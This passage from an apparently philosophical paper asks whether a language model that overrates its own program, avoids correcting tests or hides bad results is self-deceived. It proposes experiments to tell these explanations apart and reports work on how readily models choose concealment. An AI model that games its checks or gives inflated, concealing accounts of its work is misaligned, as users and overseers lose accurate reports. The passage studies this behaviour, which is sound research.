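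If a disposition to please graders counts as a motive, case C can meet all four of Mele's conditions without any such history. Mele could accept every result of the informed-rater test as an explanation of how the bias arose and still see no need to call the bias a deceiver.

The two views may make different predictions about later training. If the false estimate helped the model earn rewards, training should also have favoured behaviour that protected it, such as skipping tests that might correct it. If the false estimate was a by-product, training would not have favoured protecting it. A model that runs every available test and still overrates its program is therefore more likely to have an ordinary learned bias. A model that skips tests that might correct its estimate might be protecting that estimate, or might just have learned to save time, so researchers would need to check whether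 it also skips quick tests that are unlikely to reveal anything.

### From function to intention

Of the four men with heart trouble, Tom is mistaken, Ray's distortion is motivated but does not have the function of misleading him, Luis's has that function, and Hugh misleads himself on purpose. Case B is like Tom's if easy training tasks produced the bias, and like Ray's if the bias is a side effect of a disposition to please. It is like Luis's only if training favoured the inflated estimate because it was misleading. Case C is like Luis's if training favoured the excuses because they misled the model. It is like Ray's if the model makes them out of an interest in approval and training did not favour them for misleading it. Case A is like none of the four, since the model's estimate is correct.

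To place the model with Hugh, researchers would need evidence that it represents misleading itself as an aim and adjusts its means to that aim. They could offer it two checks that take no extra effort, one of whether the program works and one of its formatting. A model that aimed to keep its estimate high would decline the first check when the evidence was weak and accept the second. The researchers could then make the test results appear automatically, so that the model could no longer avoid them by declining the check. If the model switched to reading only the line that counts the successes, and found another way to keep its estimate high when they removed that line, a fixed habit would be a poor explanation.

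The model might do all this to keep bad news from the user rather than from itself. The researchers should repeat the experiment after telling the model that the user already has the full results. If the model still avoids the results, it may be trying to keep its own estimate high, because avoiding them can no longer fool the user.

Shkolnikov's last experiment gives some reason to doubt that models readily form plans to mislead. Some prompts gave the models an objective and circumstances that made concealment useful, and others also supplied concealment as a tactic. Supplying the tactic raised the preference for concealment by a further 48 percentage points in one model and 24 in the other. When the models reasoned before answering, and he cut the reasoning off before it committed them to an answer, the differences were still 36 and 29 points. Giving the models a reason to mislead was therefore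 far from equivalent to giving them a plan for doing so. But an objective stated in a prompt is a much weaker influence than thousands of rounds of training, which might supply the tactic that the prompt left out.

Shkolnikov adds that he knows of no experiment showing that a deceptive objective originated in a model. He thinks agency requires a system to have its own objective, and that training or the prompt could always have supplied the objective. This is a fair objection to calling the model an independent agent, but it does not rule out that the model deceives itself as Hugh does. Hugh would still be misleading himself intentionally if a friend had suggested the plan, as long as he adopted it and changed doctors to carry it out.
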